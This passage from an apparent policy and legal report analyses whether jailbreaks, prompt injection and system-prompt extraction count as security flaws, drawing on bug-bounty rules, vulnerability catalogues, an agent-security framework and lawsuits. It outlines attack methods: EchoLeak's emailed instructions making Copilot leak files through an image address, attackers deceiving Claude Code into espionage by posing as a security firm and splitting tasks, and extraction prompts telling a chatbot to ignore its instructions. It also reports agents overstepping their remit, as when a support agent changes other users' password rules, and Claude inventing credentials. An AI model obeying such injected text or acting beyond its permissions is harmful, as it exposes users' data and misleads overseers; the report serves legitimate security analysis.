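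The company also decides whether a report about its own product is valid. Microsoft can reject a submission at its "sole discretion", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for deciding whether a vulnerability exists. Both have an interest in the outcome, because recognising a vulnerability can cost them money and embarrass them. Anthropic also asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to anyone until it gives written permission. If that rule covers jailbreaks, a researcher who gets no reply must keep quiet indefinitely. If it doesn't, the researcher can publish at once, which may be worse for the public.

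The companies can reply that they are also the ones paying, and that reports sent through a safety channel may still be acted on. OpenAI moves misdirected reports to the right team, and Microsoft has told researchers that reports of harmful content help it set its standards. The companies also have a strong commercial reason to prevent embarrassing outputs from their models. None of this lets an outsider check whether a particular report led to a repair. A company could publish what it did about each serious jailbreak without calling the jailbreak a security flaw.

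### Dangerous jailbreaks and minor bugs

Some jailbreaks matter more than most software bugs. A moderate cross-site scripting flaw in Copilot lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser, and Microsoft pays at most $1,000 for reporting one. Advice that helps someone cause an epidemic could do far more damage. The same goes for help with intrusion. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) noted how quickly people got past the restriction meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. It seems absurd to treat such a failure as a content problem, alongside swearing.

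But how dangerous a failure is does not determine whether it is a safety failure or a security incident. Faulty brakes can kill more people than a burglar, but they are still a safety defect. The safety view needs a way to rank failures by danger, and the companies have begun to build one. The rewards of $25,000 for universal jailbreaks are close to what OpenAI and Microsoft normally pay for a critical security flaw. Anthropic is also drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with the companies in Project Glasswing, which use its models to secure their software. The objection is stronger against Microsoft's rules, which give harmful content no severity rating even when it concerns weapons.

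### Why a refusal rate cannot be patched

The best practical argument for a separate safety channel is that a team can't fix a jailbreak and close the case as it would with an ordinary security bug. A security team that receives a report of SQL injection repeats the attack, replaces the faulty code, and closes the case once the attack fails. A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to replace. The team can block the reported wording, but other wordings will work, and retraining the model may also change its answers to harmless questions. Even Anthropic's filters let some jailbreaks through, and a team can't close a case while a percentage of attacks still succeeds.

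Under OpenAI's safety programme, a report about an outsider hijacking an agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. The rule saves staff from investigating accidents they cannot reproduce, but it can exclude dangerous attacks. An attack that works on one agent in three would fall below the threshold, yet someone who sent it to 3,000 mailboxes could expect about 1,000 successes.

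Security teams are also more used to managing failure rates than this argument implies. Spam filters and fraud detectors let some attacks through every day, and the people who run them measure the share, try to reduce it and investigate the worst failures. Developers could handle jailbreaks in the same way. They have good reason not to promise a patch if none is possible, but that does not justify leaving a report unanswered. The lack of a patch also does not distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, which is just as hard to fix and which Microsoft still rates as critical when it exposes another user's data.

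## The view that the label depends on whose boundary is crossed

Microsoft's severity ratings for prompt injections depend on whose data an attack exposes, so two attacks with identical wording can be rated differently. The fourth view generalises from this practice and holds that what matters is whether someone reaches data or powers that belong to another person, whatever technique they use. Burglary similarly depends on whose house someone enters and steals from, not on whether they pick the lock.

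Most of the six test cases are easy to sort this way. Three are security breaches, because the poisoned email reaches the mailbox owner's files, the stolen keys let a thief spend a customer's money, and the break-in reaches a company that may have no dealings with the provider. The person who coaxes the chatbot and the false professional get only text that a model wrote for them, so their cases are matters for the contract or the developer's safety team. The extracted system prompt is harder to place, because the hidden text belongs to the shop, but the shop invited the customer to talk to the assistant that holds it.

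### Four checks on what an agent does

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, offer a technical basis for this view. They argue that researchers judge agents by whether an action looks harmful, although the same command can be routine or an attack depending on who gave it. In their framework, an agent is secure only if four properties hold at every step:

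- Source authorization: the command comes from someone whom the deployer, the business that runs the agent, has authorized to give commands.
- Task alignment: the agent's overall goal is one that it may pursue and that an authorized person has approved.
- Action alignment: each action serves that goal. An agent told to buy groceries within a weekly budget fails if it also buys an expensive blender.
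- Data isolation: information stays within the boundaries between users, sessions, tasks and levels of privilege. A legal research agent fails if it learns a sealed witness's name from one lawyer on Monday and mentions it to a lawyer on another case on Friday.

In a jailbreak, the person typing is a legitimate user, so source authorization holds. Task alignment fails because the user has set a goal that nobody may set, such as turning a pathogen into a weapon. Task alignment also fails in a direct prompt injection, where the user's request conflicts with the developer's instructions. In an indirect injection, source authorization fails first, because the command comes from a web page or an email, which has no authority to give commands. Checking who sent a command therefore does nothing against a jailbreak, and checking the wording is an unreliable defence against indirect injection because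 the same words could be a genuine request from the user.

One failure can lead to others. In an example from the paper, a help-desk agent is investigating why an employee, Bob, can't log in. It finds a log entry from an outside address that falsely lists Bob as an administrator, and accepts it as true. The agent then changes its goal to giving Bob administrator rights, grants them, and stores the false fact in its memory, which a later session relies on. The four properties fail in turn, and a check on any of them would have interrupted the attack. A benchmark that wipes the agent's memory between tasks would miss the last failure.

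To support the claim that you can't tell attacks from ordinary work by their content, one of the researchers examined all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that plant instructions where an agent will read them. For every task, the researcher could write a plausible scenario in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. Making an outsider the owner of a software project might be part of hiring a new technical lead, and emailing someone's passport and bank details might be part of a visa application.

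This shows only that an innocent explanation is possible. One task is to move $30,000 in transfers of less than $10,000 each. The researcher explains this as a down payment split to stay under daily transfer limits, but a bank would still be right to ask questions. The content of a command is evidence, though not conclusive, about whether it is an attack.

Siu and colleagues also do not test a defence built on their four properties. They point out that existing tools approximate each one, for example by sending untrusted content through a separate model with fewer privileges. Some separation of this kind is probably necessary, because the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models are bad at identifying which sources in their own inputs are authorized.

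The framework also does not go as far as the boundary view. Siu and colleagues call all four properties security properties, so for them a jailbreak is still a security failure, though a different one from an indirect injection. Someone who holds the boundary view has to add that a jailbreaker can break the deployer's rules about permitted goals without touching anything that belongs to someone else. That is a claim about whose interests security should protect, and it needs its own argument.

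### Attack types under the CFAA

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar's 2024 draft, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, examines how American law treats the same distinctions. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker types the prompt or plants it for someone else's model to read, and by whether the attack only gets information or also harms the system. It uses "prompt injection" for all of these, including what this report calls jailbreaks.

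| Attack | Only gets information | Damages or repurposes the system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, by someone with no right to use the system | liability almost certain under (a)(2) | liability under (a)(5) if there is damage, and under (a)(2) if the attack also gets information |
| Direct, by an account holder | uncertain under (a)(2), unlikely under (a)(5)(A) | possible under (a)(5)(A), especially if the effects last or reach other users |
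| Indirect | less likely, because an innocent user does the accessing | uncertain, because the attacker's intent and role are open to dispute |

The account holder's position depends on what counts as a separate "area" of a model, and Albert and colleagues find two answers in *Van Buren*. In some passages the Supreme Court wrote of "entering" an area. A user who gets a model to reveal private training data through the ordinary text box has not entered one, much like a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into telling a secret. In other passages the Court wrote of obtaining information located in areas that are off limits. Under that wording, staying outside the area is no defence, and obtaining the data may be enough.

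Albert and colleagues suggest that a court might instead treat a model as one big database with no separate areas, and they expect this to widen liability. Their reasoning seems to imply narrower liability, though, because a user who is allowed into the only area cannot enter a closed one.

Their treatment of damage is closer to the boundary view. In a dispute between Pulte Homes, a builder, and a labour union, the Sixth Circuit held that a flood of calls and emails could damage a company's systems by making them harder to use. Albert and colleagues infer that a prompt which interrupts a chatbot's service for other people would count as damage, and that one which corrupts the model's answers to other people probably would too. A prompt that produces a strange answer only for its author is a much weaker case. A provider would also have to show that the prompt caused the damage, which could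 be difficult because models sometimes develop behaviour that nobody intended.

The Act covers the poisoned email less clearly than the boundary view would suggest. Although the attack is the plainest example of someone reaching another person's data, the innocent mailbox owner arguably does the accessing, and copying files is not "damage". *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, describes how such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding authorized access. Congress may have left this gap in the statute, but the attacker has still copied the owner's files.

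Albert and colleagues also consider a free-speech defence under the First Amendment. In 2008 the Boston transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk on how to ride the subway for free, arguing that the talk would be a harmful transmission under paragraph (a)(5)(A). The judge doubted that the paragraph covered speech to an audience, but the case settled before the court issued an opinion. Albert and colleagues think a defendant could make a similar argument about a prompt in plain English, although they accept that a court might treat a prompt like computer code because of what it does. On the boundary view, plain English should make little difference, because people also commit fraud in plain English.

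### How the catalogues classify the same acts

Security organisations maintain several catalogues of weaknesses and attacks, which engineers use to decide what to record and fix. Some catalogues classify events by technique, some by cause and some by harm, so one event can have several correct labels.

OWASP's list of the main risks in language-model applications mixes these approaches. "Prompt injection" names a technique, while other categories name a result or a design mistake. In an early edition, OWASP's *LLM01* gave system-prompt extraction as an example of prompt injection, alongside a CV with hidden instructions. The 2025 edition gave "system prompt leakage" its own category. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renamed it "hidden context exposure", to cover anything an attacker can read back that the application does not show its users. The category is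 now defined more by what the attacker gets. "Excessive agency", the risk of giving models too much power to act, rose to third place as developers gave models more tools. OWASP (2026) also cross-references the risks to several of the other catalogues, so security teams can translate between them.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. ATLAS separates attackers' aims (tactics) from their techniques, and lists jailbreaking, prompt injection and system-prompt extraction as distinct techniques. It has placed jailbreaking under the aims of gaining privileges and evading defences, whether or not those privileges expose anyone else. NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's objective, which is why it has a separate category for jailbreaks.

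MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by their root cause. *CWE-1427* covers applications that build prompts from outside data such that the model cannot tell the data from the developer's directions. The entry belongs to the same family as command injection. In one example, a user inserts a request for a pirate poem about parrots into an application built to compare two software weaknesses. The cause is the same whatever the consequences, which MITRE calls "entirely contextual". The model might produce a racial slur, or, if its output goes to a program that executes code, an attacker could take control of a computer.

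MITRE warns that a jailbreak or an indirect injection may have a different root cause and need a different entry. A neighbouring entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a model's output against the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". Because the entry includes content policy, a developer could record a forbidden answer coaxed from a chatbot as the result of a software weakness. But a weakness is a type of mistake, and a separate catalogue records vulnerabilities in particular products.

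That catalogue is the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where a flaw in a particular product gets a shared reference number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, come closest to a test of harm. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", or as conditions that allow the violation of a security policy. Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and the rules list an increase in an attacker's access as one example of a security impact.

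Another rule excludes most jailbreaks more directly. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter that estimates whether a request is dangerous is inherently imperfect in this sense. The numbering organisations, many of which are the products' own suppliers, also may not decide solely because a product uses AI, so they have to base any exclusion on the kind of failure.

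The catalogue's rules also allow a vulnerability to get a number whether or not a fix exists, so OpenAI's reason for keeping safety issues out of its security programme, that they are hard to fix, would not exclude a vulnerability from the catalogue. Numbering organisations that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists. This lets outsiders take a report further after a company rejects it.

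The supplier still has a good deal of influence, because if it declares that its own product has a vulnerability, the other organisations should normally agree. The definition also refers to violations of an "explicit or implicit security policy", so a company that wrote its content rules as a security policy, as Google comes close to doing, could argue that a jailbreak belongs in the catalogue.

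In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is a hazard. If someone is poisoned with a recipe obtained by jailbreaking a model, that is an AI incident under this definition, even though the person who got the recipe crossed no boundary in a computer.

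| Catalogue or definition | Sorts mainly by | Coaxed chatbot | Poisoned email |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | technique, result and design, mixed | prompt injection | prompt injection, perhaps with excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | technique and attacker's aim | jailbreak | indirect prompt injection |
| NIST | attacker's objective | misuse enablement | privacy compromise |
| CWE | root cause | perhaps CWE-1426 | CWE-1427 or an entry on untrusted sources |
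| CVE | security impact | usually no entry | vulnerability in the assistant |
| OECD | harm to people and society | incident only if such harm follows | incident if it violates the owner's rights |

The boundary view roughly matches which reports AI companies accept. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found prompt injection in scope in 71% of cases and jailbreaking in only 27%. Traditional security flaws and model extraction, which means copying a company's model, were each in scope in 90%. Harmful output was in scope in 45%, so some companies apparently accept reports of harmful output but not of the jailbreaks that produce it. More than a third of the companies offered no channel for reports.

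According to CVE Board minutes, the board's working group on AI, which was drafting guidance on when such flaws should get CVE numbers, reported that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. This likely explains the pattern, since applications are usually where models handle other people's data. In November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page kept by Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, listed 29 catalogued vulnerabilities under the CWE entry on prompts.

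Some of them clearly cross a boundary. CIRCL also records a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, that could let an attacker use prompt injection to take the contents of a private discussion. The GCVE database describes an indirect injection in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. An attacker could put files in a code project that replaced the AI assistant's standing instructions when someone opened the project. Combined with other features, this could leak data or run commands on the victim's computer. The cataloguers listed two causes for the flaw, using the entry on prompts and an older one for functions that come from an untrusted source.

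### EchoLeak

The best-known indirect injection in the catalogue is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, disclosed it in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails, documents and chats to answer questions.

An outsider sent the worker an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. The worker did not have to open it. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files and followed the instructions. It put confidential details from the files into the web address of an image. When the worker's software tried to load the image, it sent those details to the outsider. The attack had to get past several protections, including a filter meant to catch injected instructions.

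Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflected a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers and said that the flaw had affected no customers, so EchoLeak was a vulnerability without a known security incident. Customers had nothing to install, but the current CVE rules recommend publishing a flaw that could do significant harm even if only the supplier has to act.

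If the worker had typed the same instructions into Copilot, it would have searched files the worker was already allowed to read, and nobody would have gained new access. With the emailed instructions, in the terms of Siu and colleagues, source authorization failed because the email had no authority to command Copilot, and data isolation failed when the details left the company. Aim Labs called this kind of flaw a "scope violation", in which untrusted text from outside leads a model to use privileged data. The loss of the files would have qualified for a CVE number, but getting past the filter probably would not have, under the current rule on imperfect detection.

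### One campaign, two labels

An event can also be a policy violation for one company and a breach for another. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

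The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic called this a jailbreak, though lying about purpose and splitting up a task are also typical of policy evasion. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per operation. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities.

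For Anthropic, this was misuse of its service. According to Anthropic, the attackers did not take other customers' data or get into the company's own systems. For the organisations they entered, it was a security breach, because outsiders had used stolen credentials to reach private data. The breach would have been just as serious if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, where Anthropic's policy would not have applied. If they had used the same deception to get Claude to test a network they owned, they would have violated Anthropic's policy without causing a breach.

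A test based on technique fits this event poorly, because it gives the jailbreak one label and applies it to everyone involved. Under the boundary view, the label is decided separately for each organisation. The provider's part still matters, because Anthropic was in a position to stop all the operations at once, which no single victim could do. Whether a provider in that position must tell anyone is a matter for reporting rules.

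### Whose secret and whose agent

Whether system-prompt extraction crosses a boundary depends heavily on what "belongs" means. Microsoft does not consider extraction a vulnerability. Yet in November 2026 VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, catalogued a case in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree Solutions. A logged-in user could tell the product's chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. CIRCL records that VulnCheck gave the flaw a medium score of 5.3, with a low impact on confidentiality. The user was entitled to use the assistant but, in VulnCheck's view, not to read the developer's instructions to it.

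One way to decide such cases is by what the prompt contains. Revealing an instruction to recommend the shop's own brand may embarrass the shop, but it gives the customer no new power. MITRE's entry on prompts describes a joke-telling agent whose system prompt contains a secret token. If a token like that opened another system, revealing it would be much like handing over a password. MITRE first suggests telling the agent not to reveal the token, which it thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Its other suggestion, keeping secrets out of the prompt, is much safer because models can so often be persuaded to ignore their instructions. But if the contents decide the label, a user who asks to see a hidden prompt can't know beforehand whether the request will count as harmless curiosity or theft.

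The provider is also a party whose boundary can be crossed, and it can claim that a jailbreaker who reaches a restricted ability, such as Fable 5's skill at hacking, has taken something that belongs to it. A defender of the boundary view can answer that a customer who receives text hasn't taken the model or anyone else's data, whereas someone who copies the model's parameters takes something the company never offered. That answer is convincing when a jailbreak makes the model play a foul-mouthed pirate, but it is weaker for distillation, because distillation can give a rival a good part of the model's ability.

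Agents that act for their own user are an even harder case. Suppose a customer gives an agent their password and sends it to a shop's website, but the shop bans agents. Both the customer and the shop have some claim to decide who may enter, because the account belongs to one and the website to the other. The customer's command therefore doesn't settle whether the agent has crossed the shop's boundary, a question courts have begun to consider in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

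An agent can also harm other people without any attacker. Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks a support agent to find out why they can't log in. The agent attributes the problem to the organisation's password policy and changes the rules for other users. A check on the command's source would have found nothing wrong, because it came from a legitimate user, but the agent altered settings that the user had no right to change. The change is a loss of integrity for those other users, and their employer may reasonably call it a security incident. The user, who asked only for help with a login, does not seem to have done anything wrong.

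## What courts have done with cases about prompts

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued three competitors in 2025 over prompts they had typed into the chatbot. It used nearly every legal theory that a provider could apply to a prompt. It dropped one suit and settled the other two, so no court gave a final judgment on any of these theories. Microsoft's suit over stolen account keys has a stronger legal basis, but mostly for reasons unrelated to prompts.

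### The suit against Pathway Medical

Healthcare professionals can use OpenEvidence without limit if they register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers. Everyone else gets two questions a week and a model trained on less data. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed on 26 February, Louis Mullie registered in September 2024 with the number of a real medical professional in Florida. Mullie is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of Pathway Medical, a Montreal company with a competing chatbot.

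OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie sent dozens of prompts on 9 November meant to extract its system prompt. Some added the request to an ordinary question about a drug. Others told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, misspelt the word "prompt", or presented the request as a question about what to prescribe. He also typed "Haha pwned!!", which OpenEvidence called a taunt. Articles about prompt injection often use the phrase as an example, so it is better evidence that he knew the technique than that he wanted to humiliate anyone.

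OpenEvidence accepted that AI companies may test each other's products, which it compared to a soft-drink maker buying a competitor's bottle and tasting it. It argued that extracting a system prompt was more like sneaking into the competitor's building, or posing as a trusted supplier, to get the recipe. It sued under the CFAA, the federal trade-secret and digital copyright laws, Massachusetts unfair-competition law, and its own terms of use.

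Pathway Medical replied in June with its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that the core allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no NPI of his own and had used his real name and email address. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who was not a doctor, had registered as one on Pathway's service.

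### Whether anyone may question a public chatbot

Pathway's main defence to the CFAA claim was that OpenEvidence ran a public website. It relied on *hiQ*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that public LinkedIn profiles had no gates restricting access. Anyone could have asked the free version Mullie's questions without an account, so on this argument the false number gave him no access that the public lacked.

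The argument is good for any single prompt but weaker for all of them together. At two questions a week, a member of the public would have needed at least three months to send two dozen prompts. The registered version also ran on a more powerful model, and *hiQ* concerned the parts of a website that anyone can see. Pathway wrote that the content its staff reached was publicly available, but OpenEvidence described two services with different models and limits. A court would have had to find out whether both versions used the same system prompt.

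It is also unclear whether asking for an NPI counts as a closed gate. OpenEvidence called the number a stolen credential, but the government publishes NPIs in a searchable directory, so entering one doesn't prove who the user is. On Kerr's theory, a real barrier has to check identity, and asking for an NPI checks it about as well as asking for a name.

OpenEvidence's best CFAA argument was that Pathway used the service again after OpenEvidence's lawyers sent it a letter on 19 December 2024 demanding that it stop. OpenEvidence alleged that this happened while engineers were blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway's brief cites *Power Ventures* for the rule that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability, but Power Ventures lost that case because it carried on after receiving such a letter. The latest date OpenEvidence gave for any access was also 19 December, so much would have depended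 on whether anyone at Pathway had read the letter by then.

Pathway also argued that it had obtained no information and done no damage. The CFAA punishes attempts, but a company that sues under it must show damage or loss. OpenEvidence claimed that investigating and blocking the accounts had cost it well over $5,000 and that it had lost customers to Pathway. Pathway replied that blocking a competitor that has done no harm is not a loss, and noted that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* had described damage and loss as technological harms. The investigation is the stronger part of OpenEvidence's claim, because the Act's definition of loss includes "the cost of responding to an offense". OpenEvidence also relied on paragraph (a)(5)(A), which requires harm to data or systems, but it described no such harm.

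The contract claim had fewer gaps. OpenEvidence's terms forbid impersonation, false registration details and any "attempt to circumvent any protective technological measure", so a user can break them without extracting anything. Pathway argued that a website cannot bind people who never click to accept its terms. That argument is weaker for Mullie, who had registered, than for an anonymous visitor, although OpenEvidence did not describe a box he had to tick to accept the terms. Pathway also argued that a conversation "that went nowhere" had not harmed OpenEvidence, and Massachusetts law requires a plaintiff to show harm.

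### Prompting as theft of a trade secret

Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting part of the suit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act prohibits acquiring a secret through improper means, and disclosing or using a secret acquired that way. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

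A chatbot's answers could fall on either side of that line. In a separate suit, against the medical network Doximity, the defendants argued that the system prompt was not secret, because they had merely asked the chatbot for it and anyone else could do the same. The law firm Steptoe compares this to buying a device in a shop and taking it apart, which is lawful. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, compares successful extraction to injecting someone with a truth drug, as in old spy films. The false NPI made OpenEvidence's case easier, because lying about who you are is misrepresentation in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether a person misrepresents anything by giving a machine a misleading instruction.

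The claim also depends on how well the chatbot's instructions are protected. If the chatbot refuses to reveal them, the owner can show that it took care to keep them secret, but the other side has acquired nothing. Once the chatbot does reveal them, the owner's precautions look poor. The law firm Troutman (2025) asked whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. One leak need not end the secrecy, just as a company does not lose its rights by being burgled once. But it is hard to call the instructions well guarded if the chatbot would also reveal them to the next visitor.

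Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts, and that the trade-secret law does not cover attempts. But OpenEvidence had pleaded "actual or threatened" misappropriation, and a court can prohibit threatened misappropriation, so a failed attempt might have supported an injunction even if OpenEvidence could not recover damages. In Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*, the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler identified the failed attempt as the underlying issue in the suits against both Pathway and Doximity.

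OpenEvidence also never said what its secret contained. It called the system prompt a "crown jewel" and a "blueprint" but did not show it to the court, even under seal. Pathway's stronger argument was that a judge cannot tell whether a text deserves protection without knowing roughly what is in it. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts, but that proves little about whether OpenEvidence's was secret.

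### Prompting as picking a digital lock

In its claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), OpenEvidence counted its NPI check, passwords, account blocks and the chatbot's built-in refusals as measures that control access to its copyrighted work.

In response, Pathway cited a 2024 ruling by a federal court in Massachusetts that entering a valid username and password is not circumvention, even if the person has no permission to use them. It also cited another court's ruling that the DMCA does not cover a measure that blocks one way in but "leaves another route wide open", as the free version arguably did. Finally, it relied on the Copyright Office's view that prompting is not circumvention. That view does not bind courts, but it is the closest thing to an official opinion on prompts under the DMCA.

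A later ruling about web crawlers gives providers little encouragement. In December 2025 Judge Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed part of the publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI (*Opinion & Order*, 2025). Ziff Davis had put instructions on its websites telling automated programs not to copy them. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), the judge found that the publisher had not shown these instructions to be a technological measure under the DMCA. A system prompt that tells a model to keep a secret is also just an instruction. But Ziff Davis's instructions were for other people's programs, which could ignore them, while OpenEvidence gave instructions to its own model, which apparently followed them. A separate filter that blocks the output would be even easier to call a technological measure.

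The court in Massachusetts never ruled on Pathway's arguments. Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence withdrew the suit without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

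### Veracity Health and the 600 questions

In June 2025 OpenEvidence sued Veracity Health in California. It alleged that Veracity had asked more than 600 tailored questions and used the answers to build a model that closely imitated OpenEvidence's. The alleged conduct is distillation, on a far smaller scale than the campaigns against Claude.

OpenEvidence sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition. It did not bring a trade-secret claim, and Steptoe suggests this may be because a chatbot's questions and answers are visible to anyone who uses it. The companies told the court on 31 October that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The case therefore did not test whether a court would enforce a ban on copying a model through its answers, the kind of term Henderson and Lemley expect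 to fail.

### Doximity and the January 2026 ruling

OpenEvidence had sued Doximity in Massachusetts six days before it sued Veracity. It alleged that senior executives had posed as physicians to get accounts and had asked the chatbot for its rules and its "secret code", including by having the model play a character who was allowed to answer. According to Beck Reed Riden, OpenEvidence also accused Doximity of repeating queries to build up a set of questions and answers, and of showing pharmaceutical executives poor answers it had obtained with misleading prompts.

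According to Legal.io's *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI*, the first complaint included the trade-secret, CFAA and DMCA claims from the Pathway suit. It also included breach of contract, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one should pay for), trespass to chattels, unfair competition, defamation and a claim under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising. In September 2025 Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case and accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

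OpenEvidence filed a new complaint that dropped its most novel theories, the trade-secret and copyright claims, rather than defend them. It kept the CFAA, contract and unjust-enrichment claims. A company might drop such claims because they are weak, or because it does not want to show its system prompt to a competitor's lawyers. Doximity denied wrongdoing and countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. The defendants later admitted that they had "caused queries regarding a 'system prompt' to be submitted", so the dispute was then mainly about whether those queries were unlawful.

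In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims go forward, according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. When a defendant asks for dismissal, a federal judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether they could plausibly support the claim. Stearns therefore did not find that anyone had hacked OpenEvidence. The allegations also combined the prompts with misuse of physicians' NPIs, so the survival of the CFAA claim does not show that the prompts alone would have been enough.

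OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026 and asked the court to dismiss all claims and counterclaims permanently. They were still exchanging evidence at the time, and OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important messages after a dispute about the history of its messaging app. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) described the case as a dispute about corporate espionage and the impersonation of doctors.

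No judge in these suits decided whether a chatbot's refusal is a gate under *Van Buren*, whether asking for a system prompt is an improper way to learn a trade secret, or whether a company can recover anything for an extraction that failed. Steptoe advises developers to expressly forbid prompt injection and model extraction in their terms, and to make users click to accept those terms.

### Microsoft and the stolen keys

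In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used its customers' stolen account keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group behind the scheme Storm-2139. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

According to Microsoft, some members of the group wrote software, others supplied and resold access, and their customers made forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. One program let people generate pictures through a stolen key without writing any code. It was also designed to stop Microsoft's service from rewriting prompts that contained words flagged by its content filters. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

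Microsoft's CFAA claim rests on the group's use of stolen account keys, and would be just as strong if the group's prompts had been harmless. An account key works like the password in *Nosal II*, so a person who uses a stolen one has no permission to enter the system.

Microsoft's other federal claims also rest on more than the words of a prompt. Its DMCA claim concerns software built to get round technical controls, which is closer to what Congress meant the statute to cover than a sentence typed into a chat window. Microsoft also sued under the Lanham Act and the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote for organised crime. RICO requires a pattern of crimes connected to an enterprise, which could describe a business that sells access through stolen keys but not a person who gets a chatbot to swear.

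### The case that nobody has brought

The legal claims in both disputes depend heavily on false or stolen credentials. If Storm-2139 had not used stolen keys, its members would be paying customers who evaded Microsoft's filters, and Microsoft would have to argue that the filters closed off part of its service. Mullie would be a doctor who unsuccessfully asked a chatbot for its instructions if he had not used a false NPI.

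The credentials also differ in strength. A thief with a stolen account key spends the customer's money and gets into an account that only the customer controls. A false NPI opens a new account at the provider's expense, and the real professional in Florida may never notice. Among the six test cases, the OpenEvidence suits are therefore closer to the false professional, with an attempted extraction added, while Storm-2139 is the stolen-key case.

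Neither dispute was only about a user coaxing a chatbot into producing forbidden text. In such a case, the defendant would have opened the account honestly and reached no one else's data. The court could not rely on impersonation or theft, and would have to decide whether the model's refusal was itself a barrier to access. A provider that can close the account has little reason to sue.

Such a case may become harder to find as providers check more users' identities. If a company reserves its least restricted models for approved professionals, people who want forbidden answers have more reason to lie about who they are. Courts could then decide many jailbreak disputes based on that lie, without ruling on the prompt.

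## Who did the accessing when an agent acts

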